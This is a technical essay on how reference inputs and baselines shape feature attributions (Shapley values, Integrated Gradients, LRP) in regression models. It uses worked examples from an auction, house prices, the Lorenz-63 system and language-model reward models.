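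In a deep network, the nearest root point may not resemble a meaningful alternative. Tiny changes to an image can shift the network's output a lot, so the difference between x and x̃ may be too small to interpret. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, list this among the reasons the deep Taylor method does not look for a root point of the whole network. The search can also fail, and it is slow when the model takes a lot of computation to run. The method instead chooses root points layer by layer, which gives the analyst more freedom. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if those root points may vary with the layer's input, the method can justify any explanation.

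Some researchers use these tiny changes on purpose. For classifiers, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) runs Integrated Gradients from the nearest adversarial example, an input altered just enough to change the predicted class. The paper also warns that the closest boundary is only one segment of the decision surface. The auction has the same problem. Its nearest root point lies on the segment where bidder 1 sets the price, so the resulting explanation leaves out the segment where bidder 2 does.

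Izzo and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't use distance. They set every feature to the same percentile of its own distribution and raise that percentile until the output reaches ỹ. Features that lower the output move from high percentiles to low ones instead. If both bidders' past bids were spread evenly between 0 and 2,000, the rule would stop at the median, (1000, 1000), and give 100 and 0. If bidder 1's past bids only went up to 1,600, it would stop at (800, 1000) and give 150 and −50. The rule treats features evenly, but its answer depends on the bidding history, which has no effect on today's price. It is also slow for deep networks, because the search time grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Izzo and colleagues tested it only on yes/no classifiers and left regression to future work.

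Averaging over many root points avoids relying on a single one. Letzgus and colleagues expect this to reduce the bias but not eliminate it, and to require considerable computing time. The result also depends on the weights. An equal-weight average of the three root points in the table gives about 117 and −17, while spreading the weight evenly over both segments gives about 124 and −24. Neither pair answers the question asked by the seller with the reserve price or the one who remembers last year.

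An average can also hide strong effects that cancel. The area scored −20 and +10 in the separate comparisons with the neighbour's house and the one across the street, but its average score is −5. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same problem in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. When they explained a prediction of 210 rentals against the whole dataset, the hour of the day had a mean score of only 3. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest score of all features, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The mean was also hard to estimate from a small sample. With 100 references, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Their references had many different outputs, but scores can cancel in the same way when all the references have the same output.

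Real cases have the advantage that someone could have meant them as the comparison. The analyst picks houses from the data with predicted prices near 310 and compares the owner's house with each. Selecting by output is essential because, as Izzo and colleagues observe, averaging over the whole dataset gives the user no control over the reference value. Merrick and Taly selected by outcome when they explained why a loan model gave a rejected applicant a default score of 0.28. Compared with all applications, whose mean score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, whose mean score was 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Part of that increase reflects the larger gap to explain, but a rejected applicant is likely to care about the comparison with accepted applicants.

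Few real cases will have a prediction of exactly ỹ, so the analyst has to include cases with predictions close to it. The scores then add up to the difference between the explained prediction and the average prediction for those cases. If that average is 308, the owner gets an explanation of a difference of 12 instead of 10. A rare reference value may have no cases near it. Even if both houses are real, Shapley values evaluate mixtures of the two, such as the floor area of a cottage with the number of rooms of a villa. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixtures, which may be unlike anything in the training data, can distort the scores.

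### Clipping

Instead of looking for a new root point, an analyst can change the function so that the old one still works. Letzgus and colleagues do this by clipping:

g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

The clipped function is zero wherever the prediction is at or below ỹ. The reference (0, 0) is therefore a root point again, although the price there is 1,000 below the reserve. With both bids at zero, g⁺ is 0. Switching only bid 1 raises it to 100, and switching only bid 2 leaves it at 0, since 900 is below the reserve. With both switched it is 100. The scores are

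bid 1: ½(100 − 0) + ½(100 − 0) = 100
bid 2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(100 − 100) = 0

Letzgus and colleagues consider this answer right, and clipping suits the auction particularly well. A seller who keeps the item when the bids are too low neither gains nor loses, so g⁺ equals the seller's gain. Letzgus and colleagues also use clipped Shapley values to evaluate their own methods, which retrain or rewrite a network so that LRP can explain g.

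The house model shows the bias that clipping can introduce. We again ask why the price is 320 rather than 310, starting from the all-zero input, whose price is 50. The area alone brings the price to 290 and the garden alone to 80, so g⁺ stays at zero until both have switched. Whichever feature switches last gets the whole 10, so each scores 5 when we average over the two orders. Clipping created this interaction between the features, which don't interact in the original model. Integrated Gradients gives a different result for the same clipped function. Along the straight line from the all-zero input, the price reaches 310 after 96% of the distance. The features share the remaining 10 in the ratio of 240 to 30, which gives 8.9 to the area and 1.1 to the garden, the same proportions as in the old explanation against zero.

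Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may introduce bias, but they expect it to introduce less than choosing a new root point would. The auction example supports this expectation. In the house model, though, the clipped scores match neither the comparison with the neighbour's house nor the one with the house across the street, and the old reference input still affects the result.

Clipping also works in only one direction. If the output at the old reference input is zero, the reference value has to satisfy

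0 ≤ ỹ ≤ f(x)

so clipping can help to answer "why is the price this high?" but not "why is it not higher?" Suppose the seller had hoped for 1,200. Then g⁺ is zero at the actual bids and at every mixture of them with (0, 0), and both bidders score zero. The mirror image, g⁻(x) = min(0, f(x) − ỹ), requires f(x) ≤ ỹ ≤ 0, which no positive price can meet. Against (0, 0) it would return the original 650 and 450.

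To find out why the price isn't 1,200, the analyst needs a reference input with a price at least that high. Against (1200, 900), bidder 1 scores −100 and bidder 2 scores 0. Against (1100, 1200), the scores are reversed. The analyst could also start from (1500, 1500) and use g⁻, which gives each bidder −50. All three answers are reasonable, since either bidder could have raised the price to 1,200. Similar questions arise in real cases. Merrick and Taly give the example of grading software that awards an essay a B+, and suggest comparing that essay with those that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays.

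### What the question needs besides a number

The question "why 1,100 rather than 1,000?" has one answer only if the user specifies a reference input, or a weighted set of them. The model then determines the reference value. With clipping, the user has to specify both the old reference input and ỹ, because together they determine the scores.

The user also has to specify a method, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different attributions for the larger of two numbers, as they did for the smaller. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire 1,100 to bid 1. With (0, 1000), bid 2 sets the price for the first five sixths of the straight line to the input, and its fall contributes −83. Bid 1 then overtakes it and contributes 183. Shapley values gave 150 for bid 1 and −50 for bid 2 with the same reference. Sarpong and Commey count the reference as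 one of five choices that can determine an attribution. The others include the path from the reference to the input and the rule for replacing an absent feature.

A quality score may not be enough to identify the comparison the user had in mind. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for networks that solve physical equations, and compares an all-zero baseline with one set to each sample's mean. For fluid flowing through a porous material, the two baselines gave explanations with nearly the same measured faithfulness but very different attributions for the same sample. The paper advises researchers to report the baseline with every attribution.

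Sometimes the missing details make no difference. In the auction, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both attribute 100 to bid 1 and 0 to bid 2 for every reference input where bid 1 is 1,000 and bid 2 is no higher. A seller who knows that bidder 1 would have set the price in either case does not have to decide what bidder 2 would have offered.

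## Which reference does a method use when the user names none?

Mamalakis and colleagues observed in 2022 that geoscientists who apply attribution methods typically do not discuss the reference. They still get scores because every attribution method has a reference in its formula or default settings.

Suppose the owner of the 120 m² house with a garden asks only "why 320,000 dollars?" An analyst might answer with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope for that feature. On the raw data, it gives the area +240 thousand and the garden +30 thousand. But analysts often standardise their data before training a neural network, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On standardised data, the same method gives +40 thousand and +15 thousand, as does SHAP with the whole dataset as its background. The first pair of scores compares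 the house with an all-zero input and the second compares it with the average house, but the owner can't tell from the scores which reference was used.

### The average in SHAP

SHAP usually computes Shapley values against background data, such as a sample of the training data, so its reference value is the average prediction over that data. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, needs the user to supply the background data. TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, needs no background data by default because it uses the trees' record of how many training cases took each branch. Higgs and colleagues therefore call its reference "arguably implicit". TreeSHAP can also use a dataset the user supplies, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two modes give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

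Kumar and colleagues' objection that no real case may have the average prediction applies to all of these versions. They also give an example in which comparison with the average can mislead someone who wants a higher prediction. The model has one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0 and a person with x = 1 has a prediction of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. This person might think that raising x further would raise the prediction, but 2 is already the maximum. The score only explains why the prediction is 2 rather than 0, so it can't be used to work out how to raise the prediction.

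"Compared with the average" can mean compared with the average prediction or with the prediction for the average input. These two differ in the same example. The average x is 0 and f(0) = 1, so x would score +1 against the average input instead of +2.

Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, SHAP divides the prediction equally among them, whatever their values. For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (10, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and each feature gets ½, although one value is a hundred times the other. If the reference is instead (1, 1), where the output is also 1, the Shapley values are +4.95 and −4.95. These cancel because the first feature is ten times its reference value and the second is a tenth of it.

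### Zero in Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients

Input×Gradient has no setting for the reference. It comes from the approximation

f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ·∂f/∂xₙ

which estimates the difference between the prediction and the output for an all-zero input from the slopes at x. Sarpong and Commey describe it as Integrated Gradients from zero with a single step. For a linear model the approximation is exact. For a curved one, the scores may not add up to the difference, so Input×Gradient can have a hidden reference and still fail to be complete.

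The meaning of an all-zero input depends on how the analyst prepared the data. In the raw coordinates of the Lorenz-63 system, zero is a state in which nothing changes, but the simulated system never reaches it. After standardisation, zero is the average state. Higgs and colleagues consider the average to be often a sensible reference for climate data, where it corresponds to the normal climate, but they warn that it is still a choice and may be a state that cannot occur.

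A zero reference also gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that such a value may matter a great deal from another point of view. In the house model, a house without a garden has garden = 0, so Input×Gradient on the raw data gives the garden a score of 0. With the average house as the reference, the missing garden lowers the predicted price by 15,000 dollars. An owner who wants to know why the house is cheap would not learn about the missing garden from the Input×Gradient score.

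Integrated Gradients lets the user choose the reference, but many implementations use an input of all zeros by default. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for image networks and a zero vector for text, and recommended checking that the network's output for that reference is close to zero. They developed the method for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, where an output near zero can mean that the network detects nothing. In a model of house prices, an output of zero is not neutral because it means the house is worth nothing.

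Black can be a poor default even for images. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a fully black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks, and that dark objects hardly appear in the explanation because their pixels are close to the reference. They compared black with random noise on 1,000 photographs and two image classifiers. They replaced each photograph's highest-attribution patches with random pixels and measured how far the classifier's score fell. On their summary measure, where lower is better, black scored 23.6 and 22.9 on the two networks, while a single noise image scored 21.5 and 21.1. The test may be biased towards noise because it also uses noise to replace patches. Goh and colleagues regard noise as no more meaningful than black, because the networks have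 never seen such images either. They suspect that no fixed reference is both suitable for every input and close to the data.

### A reference for every neuron in LRP

Mamalakis and colleagues list LRP and Input×Gradient among the methods that use a zero baseline unless modified. This is true of the basic LRP rule, but other LRP rules imply different references at each neuron. Higgs and colleagues explain these differences by how each rule reaches the neuron's root point.

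In one neuron of a price network, floor area contributes +6, the garden +2 and road noise −3, so the output is 5. The basic rule implies a reference at which all three contributions are zero. The α1β0 rule, which passes on only positive contributions, implies one at which the positive contributions have shrunk until they just balance the negative one. The γ-rule lies in between. It shrinks all three contributions, the positive ones more strongly. The table shows the scores and the contributions at the implied reference, with γ = 1.

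| Rule | Area | Garden | Road noise | Contributions at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| γ-rule | 4.62 | 1.54 | −1.15 | 1.38, 0.46, −1.85 |
| α1β0 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.25, 0.75, −3 |

Apart from rounding, each row of scores adds up to 5. Under α1β0, the reference has the same road noise as the house, so the noise cannot receive a score. An analyst who picks this rule compares the house only with equally noisy places, probably without knowing it.

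Higgs and colleagues advise against α1β0 when contributions can raise or lower a predicted number and both directions matter. They make an exception for a network that estimates radar reflectivity from satellite images, because its output cannot be negative and its developers cared mainly about extreme values.

Different defaults can make methods appear to disagree. An analyst who runs SHAP against the average and LRP against zero will get different scores even if both methods work perfectly. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore insist on the same baseline for every method in a comparison. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between six methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Different references may explain some of that disagreement, though the methods also differ in other ways.

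### Zero on a temperature scale

Some zeros are just a convention of measurement. Suppose a model predicts the average temperature of two regions of equal size, one tropical at 25°C and one polar at −15°C. The prediction is 5°C. Multiplying each temperature by its weight of ½ gives different explanations on different scales:

| Scale | Tropical input | Polar input | Prediction | Tropical score | Polar score |
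|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 25 | −15 | 5 | +12.5 | −7.5 |
| Fahrenheit | 77 | 5 | 41 | +38.5 | +2.5 |
| Kelvin | 298.15 | 258.15 | 278.15 | +149.1 | +129.1 |

The polar region lowers the prediction in Celsius but raises it in Fahrenheit and kelvin. In kelvin it contributes almost as much as the tropics.

The disagreement disappears once the user names a reference. If the reference is a year in which the tropical region was at 24°C and the polar region at −17°C, the scores are +0.5 and +1 in both Celsius and kelvin. In Fahrenheit they are +0.9 and +1.8, which are the same differences in smaller units.

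The all-zero map that Mamalakis and colleagues used represented a planet at 0°C everywhere. In kelvin, the same default would compare 2022 with a planet at absolute zero. Absolute zero is physically meaningful because nothing can be colder, but it is not a useful reference for climate.

### Reward models, where zero has no meaning

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that should be higher for answers people prefer. Developers use these numbers to train language models to give better answers. The output is a number, as in any regression, but the training data usually consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. In the standard approach, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

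P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where r is the reward. If a scores 2.1 and b scores 0.6, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If both scores were 100 higher, the difference and the probability would be the same. Training minimises −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) for pairs in which people preferred a, so it cannot tell the two sets of scores apart.

The added constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding any function c(x) of the prompt x to the reward leaves the training loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged. However, the choice of c can make the share of reward variation that lies between prompts anything from 0 to just under 100%. A reward of 2.1 for a poem and 0.6 for a recipe therefore does not show that the poem is the better answer. The proof does not cover models that learn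 to predict ratings directly. Adding a constant makes their predictions worse, and the rating scale defines what zero means.

An attribution of a reward is therefore meaningful only when the reference is another answer to the same prompt. Both rewards then contain the same c(x), which cancels when we subtract them. If the reference is an average over many prompts, as in SHAP with a general background, the difference to explain includes the gap between c(x) and its average over those prompts. The preference data do not determine that gap, so they do not determine the total that the scores should add up to.

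Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) recognised in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that a reward has no clear meaning outside a comparison. They knew of no earlier work that had applied feature importance or contrastive explanation to reward models. To explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, they rewrite both answers and check whether the preference flips. A language model makes 15 variants of each answer, one per attribute, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or verbosity. The variants make the preferred answer worse or the other answer better. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its reward, but not below that of the rejected answer. Making it encourage cheating flipped the preference.

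The reference value here is the rejected answer's reward, which is not arbitrary because both answers respond to the same prompt. But a flip shows only that the other answer's reward crossed that value. It does not divide the difference between the two rewards into parts.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also explains the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt, but without a fixed list of attributes. It trains a language model to describe behaviours that might account for the difference, then tests each description in two ways. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. On three reward models, the trained explainers passed both tests 38 to 48% of the time, compared with 19 to 23% for the method of Jiang and colleagues and 35 to 38% for untrained GPT-4o.

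Some researchers attribute rewards to pieces of text, but mainly to produce a training signal. *SCAR* (2025) computes Shapley values for spans of an answer and uses them as rewards to train the language model. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does something similar for single tokens (words or word fragments). Its worked example divides a reward of 2.1 among the three words of "I like apples" by masking them in different combinations. The implicit reference is the fully masked sentence, and the three scores can add up to 2.1 only if that sentence's reward is zero.

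*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces one token at a time with a padding token, which normally fills empty space, and records the change in reward. Any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels out of these changes. But the method then uses the changes as weights to divide up the original reward, which includes the constant. If the reward came from a model trained only on preference pairs, adding 100 to it would change every token's share without changing any preference. The paper applies the method to models that score the steps of an answer, and for these the problem depends on whether a score of zero has a meaning.

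No study appears to divide r(a) − r(b) among the parts of two answers and present the result as an explanation. *RewardExplainer* reviews earlier work on separate scores for different qualities, rewriting experiments and searches for interpretable features inside the model, but no such attribution. One obstacle is that two answers rarely line up word for word. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients need every feature to have a value in both inputs, and the fifth word of one answer may have no counterpart in the other.

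### Testing the defaults on known equations

Higgs and colleagues measured how far methods with different references diverge in a case where they could calculate the expected explanations. The state of the Lorenz-63 system changes over time according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles around two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and crosses from one to the other at irregular intervals. Small errors in the starting state hardly matter within a lobe, but near the crossing they can put a forecast in the wrong lobe.

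The network with the R² of 0.9999 has three hidden layers. The researchers simulated 200,000 time steps and trained this network to predict the state 25 steps ahead. They applied seven methods to it: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, LRP with three different rules, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values. The last two used the average state as their reference. At each of 500 states, every method produced nine scores, one for each pairing of an input variable with a forecast variable.

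To judge the scores, they calculated the true slopes of the forecast from the equations, without using the network. They put these slopes into the formulas for the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients to get three physical references.

The methods fell into three groups, each with its own physical reference: sensitivity (the gradient), attribution with an implicit reference (Input×Gradient and LRP) and attribution with an explicit one (Integrated Gradients and Shapley values). The magnitudes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was LRP with the α1β0 rule, whose scores correlated at 0.68 with Input×Gradient, compared with 0.95 for the two other LRP rules.

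Signs distinguished the groups less clearly. Scores had the same sign as the matching reference in 90 to 100% of cases, and the same sign as a mismatched reference in 65 to 76%. Someone who checked only whether each variable raised or lowered the forecast could therefore accept an explanation based on a reference that doesn't fit their question.

The grouping is expected because each physical reference uses the formula of the methods it matches. The low correlations between groups are more informative, because they show how wrong an analyst could be in substituting one kind of score for another. But they do not isolate the effect of the reference. Input×Gradient uses the slope at a single point and Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path, so their scores can differ even when both methods compare with the average state.

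In a separate test, the researchers changed only the reference, running Integrated Gradients again from an extreme state at the far left of the left lobe. The two lobes had looked roughly alike with the average state as the reference, but with the new reference, the scores were close to zero near it and grew towards the right lobe. Higgs and colleagues conclude that a variable can look important simply because its value is far from the chosen reference.

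To see where the explanations were reliable, they also measured how unevenly small errors grow in different directions from each state. This unevenness is greatest near the crossing between the lobes. As it rose, the mismatch with the corresponding physical reference fell for six of the seven methods (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80), while the network's forecast error rose slightly (0.23). These correlations are the evidence for the earlier finding that explanations agreed worst with the physics in the calm lobes, where the forecasts were best.

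Wrong slopes do little harm in the lobes, but near the crossing they would spoil the forecast, so training corrects them there. However, the relation with forecast error is weak, and part of the trend may come from the measure of agreement, which compares the direction of two sets of scores. Direction is easier to match when one direction dominates, as it does near the crossing.

Lorenz-63 is close to a best case for such a test. Its equations are exact, and computing exact Shapley values takes only eight combinations of features. A weather model, by contrast, has a vast number of strongly correlated inputs, and physicists can only approximate the true slopes. Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether operational models also combine accurate forecasts with poor explanations.

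### Do gradients avoid the problem?

Gradients need no reference, so one could argue that analysts who cannot justify a reference should use gradients instead. Higgs and colleagues add that gradients are easier to check, because weather forecasters have long calculated the same slopes from physical models. For the cyclone Xynthia, the gradients of an AI weather model highlighted the same narrow band of moisture as those of a physical model. In another comparison, however, the gradients of the AI model GraphCast overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

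A gradient measures how sensitive a forecast is to small changes in each input, but it does not explain why today's forecast differs from the average. At the centre of the Lorenz-63 system, for example, x and y are close to zero and the state can easily switch lobes, so tiny changes in either variable have large effects on the forecast. The gradient scores for both variables peak there, while their Input×Gradient scores are close to zero because the values themselves are. The gradient can help a forecaster decide which variable to measure more precisely.

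Gradients also depend on the size of the units. In the house model, the slope is 2 per square metre and 30 for a garden, so the garden has the larger gradient. If area is measured in hundreds of square metres, its slope becomes 200 and the order reverses. Moving the zero of a scale leaves a gradient unchanged, but it changes Input×Gradient, which does not depend on the size of the units. The linear attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) stays the same under both changes, provided that the reference is a named case and the analyst converts it along with the input.

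The closer a reference is to the input, the more the attribution resembles a sensitivity. When Higgs and colleagues computed Shapley values against real states close to the one they were explaining, the pattern resembled that of the gradient. SmoothTaylor, which Goh and colleagues propose as an alternative to Integrated Gradients, also needs no fixed baseline. It draws its references by adding random noise to the input, and its derivation assumes that the model's outputs for these references are about the same as its output for the input. Under that assumption, the scores have almost no difference in output to divide up, so they would not explain to an owner why a house costs 320,000 dollars rather than 310,000.

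## How can a network be made to explain its output against a chosen value?

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both take a reference input, so an analyst can change the comparison by changing that input. LRP does not take one, because its comparison is built into the rule that divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs. LRP is still attractive for large networks because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. Letzgus and colleagues therefore proposed changing the network instead of the method, so that ordinary LRP explains f(x) − ỹ for a value ỹ that the user chooses.

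They illustrate the problem with the auction, in which the bids are 1,100 and 900 and the seller has a reserve price of 1,000. A network with three hidden neurons can compute the higher of two bids exactly:

price = ½·(P₁ + P₂)⁺ + ½·(P₁ − P₂)⁺ + ½·(P₂ − P₁)⁺

The sign ⁺ stands for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The three activations are 2,000, 200 and 0, and half of their sum is 1,100. The first neuron measures the general level of the bids and the other two measure the gap between them.

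LRP gives 1,000 of the price to the level neuron and 100 to the gap neuron. The level neuron passes its 1,000 down in proportion to the bids, 550 to bidder 1 and 450 to bidder 2. Under the α1β0 rule, which passes on only positive contributions, the gap neuron gives all of its 100 to bidder 1. The totals, 650 and 450, match the Shapley values with two bids of zero as the reference. Letzgus and colleagues want 100 and 0 when the reference value is the reserve price, since only bidder 1 offered more than the reserve.

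### Why the obvious fixes fail

Subtracting 1,000 from the constant, or bias, of the network's last layer makes the network output f(x) − 1,000 but hardly changes the explanation. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), LRP conserves relevance only "up to the share absorbed by biases and stabilizers" (stabilizers are small numbers that prevent division by zero). The new bias absorbs the −1,000, so the bidders still get 650 and 450. The scores add up to 100 only if we also count the −1,000, which belongs to no bidder.

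Some versions of LRP assign no relevance to biases. They divide the new output of 100 in the old proportions, so the bidders get 59 and 41. Multiplying each of the original network's scores by (y − ỹ)/y, where y is the prediction, gives the same result. Letzgus and colleagues use this scaling as one of two simple baselines for their own methods. The other is a shift, which subtracts ỹ/d from each of the d scores and here gives 650 − 500 = 150 and 450 − 500 = −50.

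Scaling gives the right total but keeps the ratio between the scores. In the house model, the old scores of 240 for the area and 30 for the garden would stay at 8 to 1 for every reference value, so scaling could never produce the −20 and +30 from the comparison with the neighbour's house. Scaling does worse when the reference is above the prediction. If the seller asks why the price is not 1,200, the factor is −1/11 and the scores are −59 and −41, so the bidder who offered more gets most of the blame for the shortfall.

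The shift changes the ratio, but it takes no account of the model and subtracts ỹ/d even from a feature that the model doesn't use. In the auction, 150 and −50 happen to be the Shapley values against last year's sale, when bidder 2 paid 1,000 and bidder 1 didn't bid. But if the two bidders swapped their bids this year, the shift would give −50 and 150, while the comparison with last year would give 0 and 100.

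### Retraining

The first method of Letzgus and colleagues trains a second network ĝ to reproduce f(x) − ỹ, and then applies LRP to that network. Training minimises

Σ ( ĝ(xₙ) − g(xₙ) )² · 1{τ⁻ ≤ g(xₙ) ≤ τ⁺}, with g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

The last factor is 1 for cases whose prediction lies within a chosen band around the reference value and 0 for all others. With a band from −200 to 200, the new auction network would learn only from auctions that ended between 800 and 1,200. It can then use its capacity to learn the differences that matter near the reserve price. It still predicts an amount of money, unlike a classifier for "above 1,000".

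The new network could fit its targets most easily by subtracting 1,000 from the bias of its last layer, which is the fix that failed. To prevent this, Letzgus and colleagues freeze that bias or penalize changes to it. The contributions of the hidden neurons then have to add up to about 100 for the auction in question, and to about zero for an auction that ends at 1,000. Individual contributions can still be large, since a large positive one could cancel a large negative one.

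The retrained network may also base its output on different cues from the original. Letzgus and colleagues warn of "Clever Hans" effects, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. A network retrained on too narrow a set of cases might pick up a misleading cue that the original never used. It might also drop one that the original did use, and the explanation would then hide the fault the user was looking for. In their molecule example, the two networks that disagreed about the stretched bond were an original and its retrained version.

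Such differences are common among networks of equal accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 classifiers on the same data while varying one source of chance at a time: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then compared attributions between pairs of networks that assigned the same class to the same input, using LRP, Integrated Gradients and two other methods. The two networks in a pair could rely on different features. On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which features mattered most.

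This result gives some support to a precaution that Letzgus and colleagues took in their benchmark: they started each new network from the original's weights. They also suggest freezing the lower layers, or even freezing all weights and adjusting only the biases below the last layer. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with matching predictions can still have different explanations, so matching outputs are not enough to show that the retrained network works like the original.

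In *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues later added a stronger safeguard. They train the new top layers on both real data and data altered by switching off random activations in the layer below. Shapley values depend only on a function's outputs when different sets of features are present or absent. If the new layers match the old ones for every combination of activations, each activation therefore has the same Shapley value, and so the same importance, in both. The paper recommends the simplest replacement that can learn the task, because one that overfits gives unfaithful attributions. It also reports good results from copying the old top layers and adjusting them in small steps, which keeps the new layers close to the originals.

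Retraining requires the training data, or data with a similar distribution, which may be private or too large to handle. The network must be retrained for each new reference value. Letzgus and colleagues advise training until the error returns to its original level instead of stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

### Restructuring

The second method rewrites the last layers by hand, so that the network computes exactly f(x) − ỹ and its neurons no longer carry the part of the output below ỹ. The network must end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, as many image networks do.

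The first step turns the reference value into a reference activation for each neuron in the last hidden layer. If these neurons have activations aⱼ and output weights wⱼ, and the output bias is b, the analyst looks for values ãⱼ such that

Σ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ, and therefore y − ỹ = Σ (aⱼ − ãⱼ)·wⱼ + b

Many choices satisfy this condition, in the same way that many pairs of bids lead to a price of 1,000. In the auction network, one such choice is ã = (2000, 0, 0), which leaves 200 in the first gap neuron and nothing in the level neuron. Under the α1β0 rule, bidder 1 then gets 100 and bidder 2 gets 0. Another is ã = (1800, 200, 0), which leaves everything in the level neuron, so under the same rule bidder 1 gets 55 and bidder 2 gets 45.

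Letzgus and colleagues choose among these possibilities with a rule they call flooding:

ãⱼ = (aⱼ − t)⁺

where t is one number for all neurons, set so that the weighted sum equals ỹ. For a positive t, the part left to explain, aⱼ − ãⱼ, is the activation itself if it is below t, and t if it is above. In other words, the rule caps every activation at the same level. The idea behind it is that large activations represent coarse effects that all cases near the reference share, while small ones represent the fine differences that the user is asking about.

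For the auction, the condition is

½·(2000 − t)⁺ + ½·(200 − t)⁺ + ½·(0 − t)⁺ = 1000

and its solution is t = 100. The reference activations are (1900, 100, 0), which leaves (100, 100, 0). Half of this sum is 100, the amount by which the price exceeds the reserve. The level neuron accounted for 1,000 of 1,100 before, or 91%, and now accounts for 50 of 100.

The second step is needed because LRP has no rule for a neuron that outputs ρ(z) − ã, where ρ is ReLU and z is the neuron's total input. Letzgus and colleagues replace each such neuron with three ordinary ones:

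ρ(z) − ã = ρ(z − ã) + ρ(−z) − ρ(ã − z)

The proof uses the identity ρ(u) − ρ(−u) = u, which holds for every number u. Setting u = z − ã shows that the first and third terms on the right combine to z − ã, so the right side becomes z + ρ(−z) − ã. Setting u = z shows that this equals ρ(z) − ã. The two sides are therefore equal for every input, and the rewriting changes no prediction. The last hidden layer becomes three times as large, but the procedure takes about as long as ordinary LRP.

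For the case being explained, most of these copies contribute nothing. An active neuron has z = a, so only its first copy fires, with the value a − ã. If a neuron is inactive and t is positive, its ã is 0, and its second and third copies cancel. If biases get no share, restructuring then amounts to capping the activations and running LRP as before. It changes the share each neuron in the last hidden layer receives, but not how the neuron divides that share among its inputs.

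The outcome therefore depends on the LRP rule used in the layer below. The table gives the scores of bidders 1 and 2 under three rules, again with no share assigned to biases.

| Rule below the last hidden layer | Original network | Original scores, scaled | Restructured network |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1β0 | 650, 450 | 59, 41 | 77.5, 22.5 |
| γ-rule, γ = 2.5 | 681, 419 | 62, 38 | 93, 7 |
| Basic | 1,100, 0 | 100, 0 | 302.5, −202.5 |

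Under the first two rules, restructuring moves the scores most of the way, or at least about half of the way, from their scaled values to 100 and 0. Under the basic rule, scaling already gives 100 and 0, and restructuring moves the scores away from those values. The gap neuron's input of 200 is the difference between 1,100 and 900, so the basic rule divides its relevance of 50 into 275 and −225. Restructuring gives this neuron more weight, which enlarges these positive and negative scores.

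If biases do get a share under the basic rule, the bidders keep their 1,100 and 0 and the biases absorb −1,000, as if the analyst had only changed the output bias. No rewriting of the network could improve on this, because the basic rule with biases is the same as Input×Gradient, which uses only the slopes of the function, and f(x) and f(x) − ỹ have the same slopes. Restructuring needs a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes the γ-rule as a family that runs from equal treatment at γ = 0 to α1β0 as γ grows without limit, so an analyst who restructures a network also has to choose γ.

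When output weights have mixed signs, several levels t may satisfy the flooding rule's condition. For example, if three neurons have activations 10, 6 and 2 and weights 1, −2 and 2, the output is 2. For a reference value of 1, the levels 1, 3 and 9 all satisfy the condition, and the first neuron's contribution is 1, 3 or 9, respectively.

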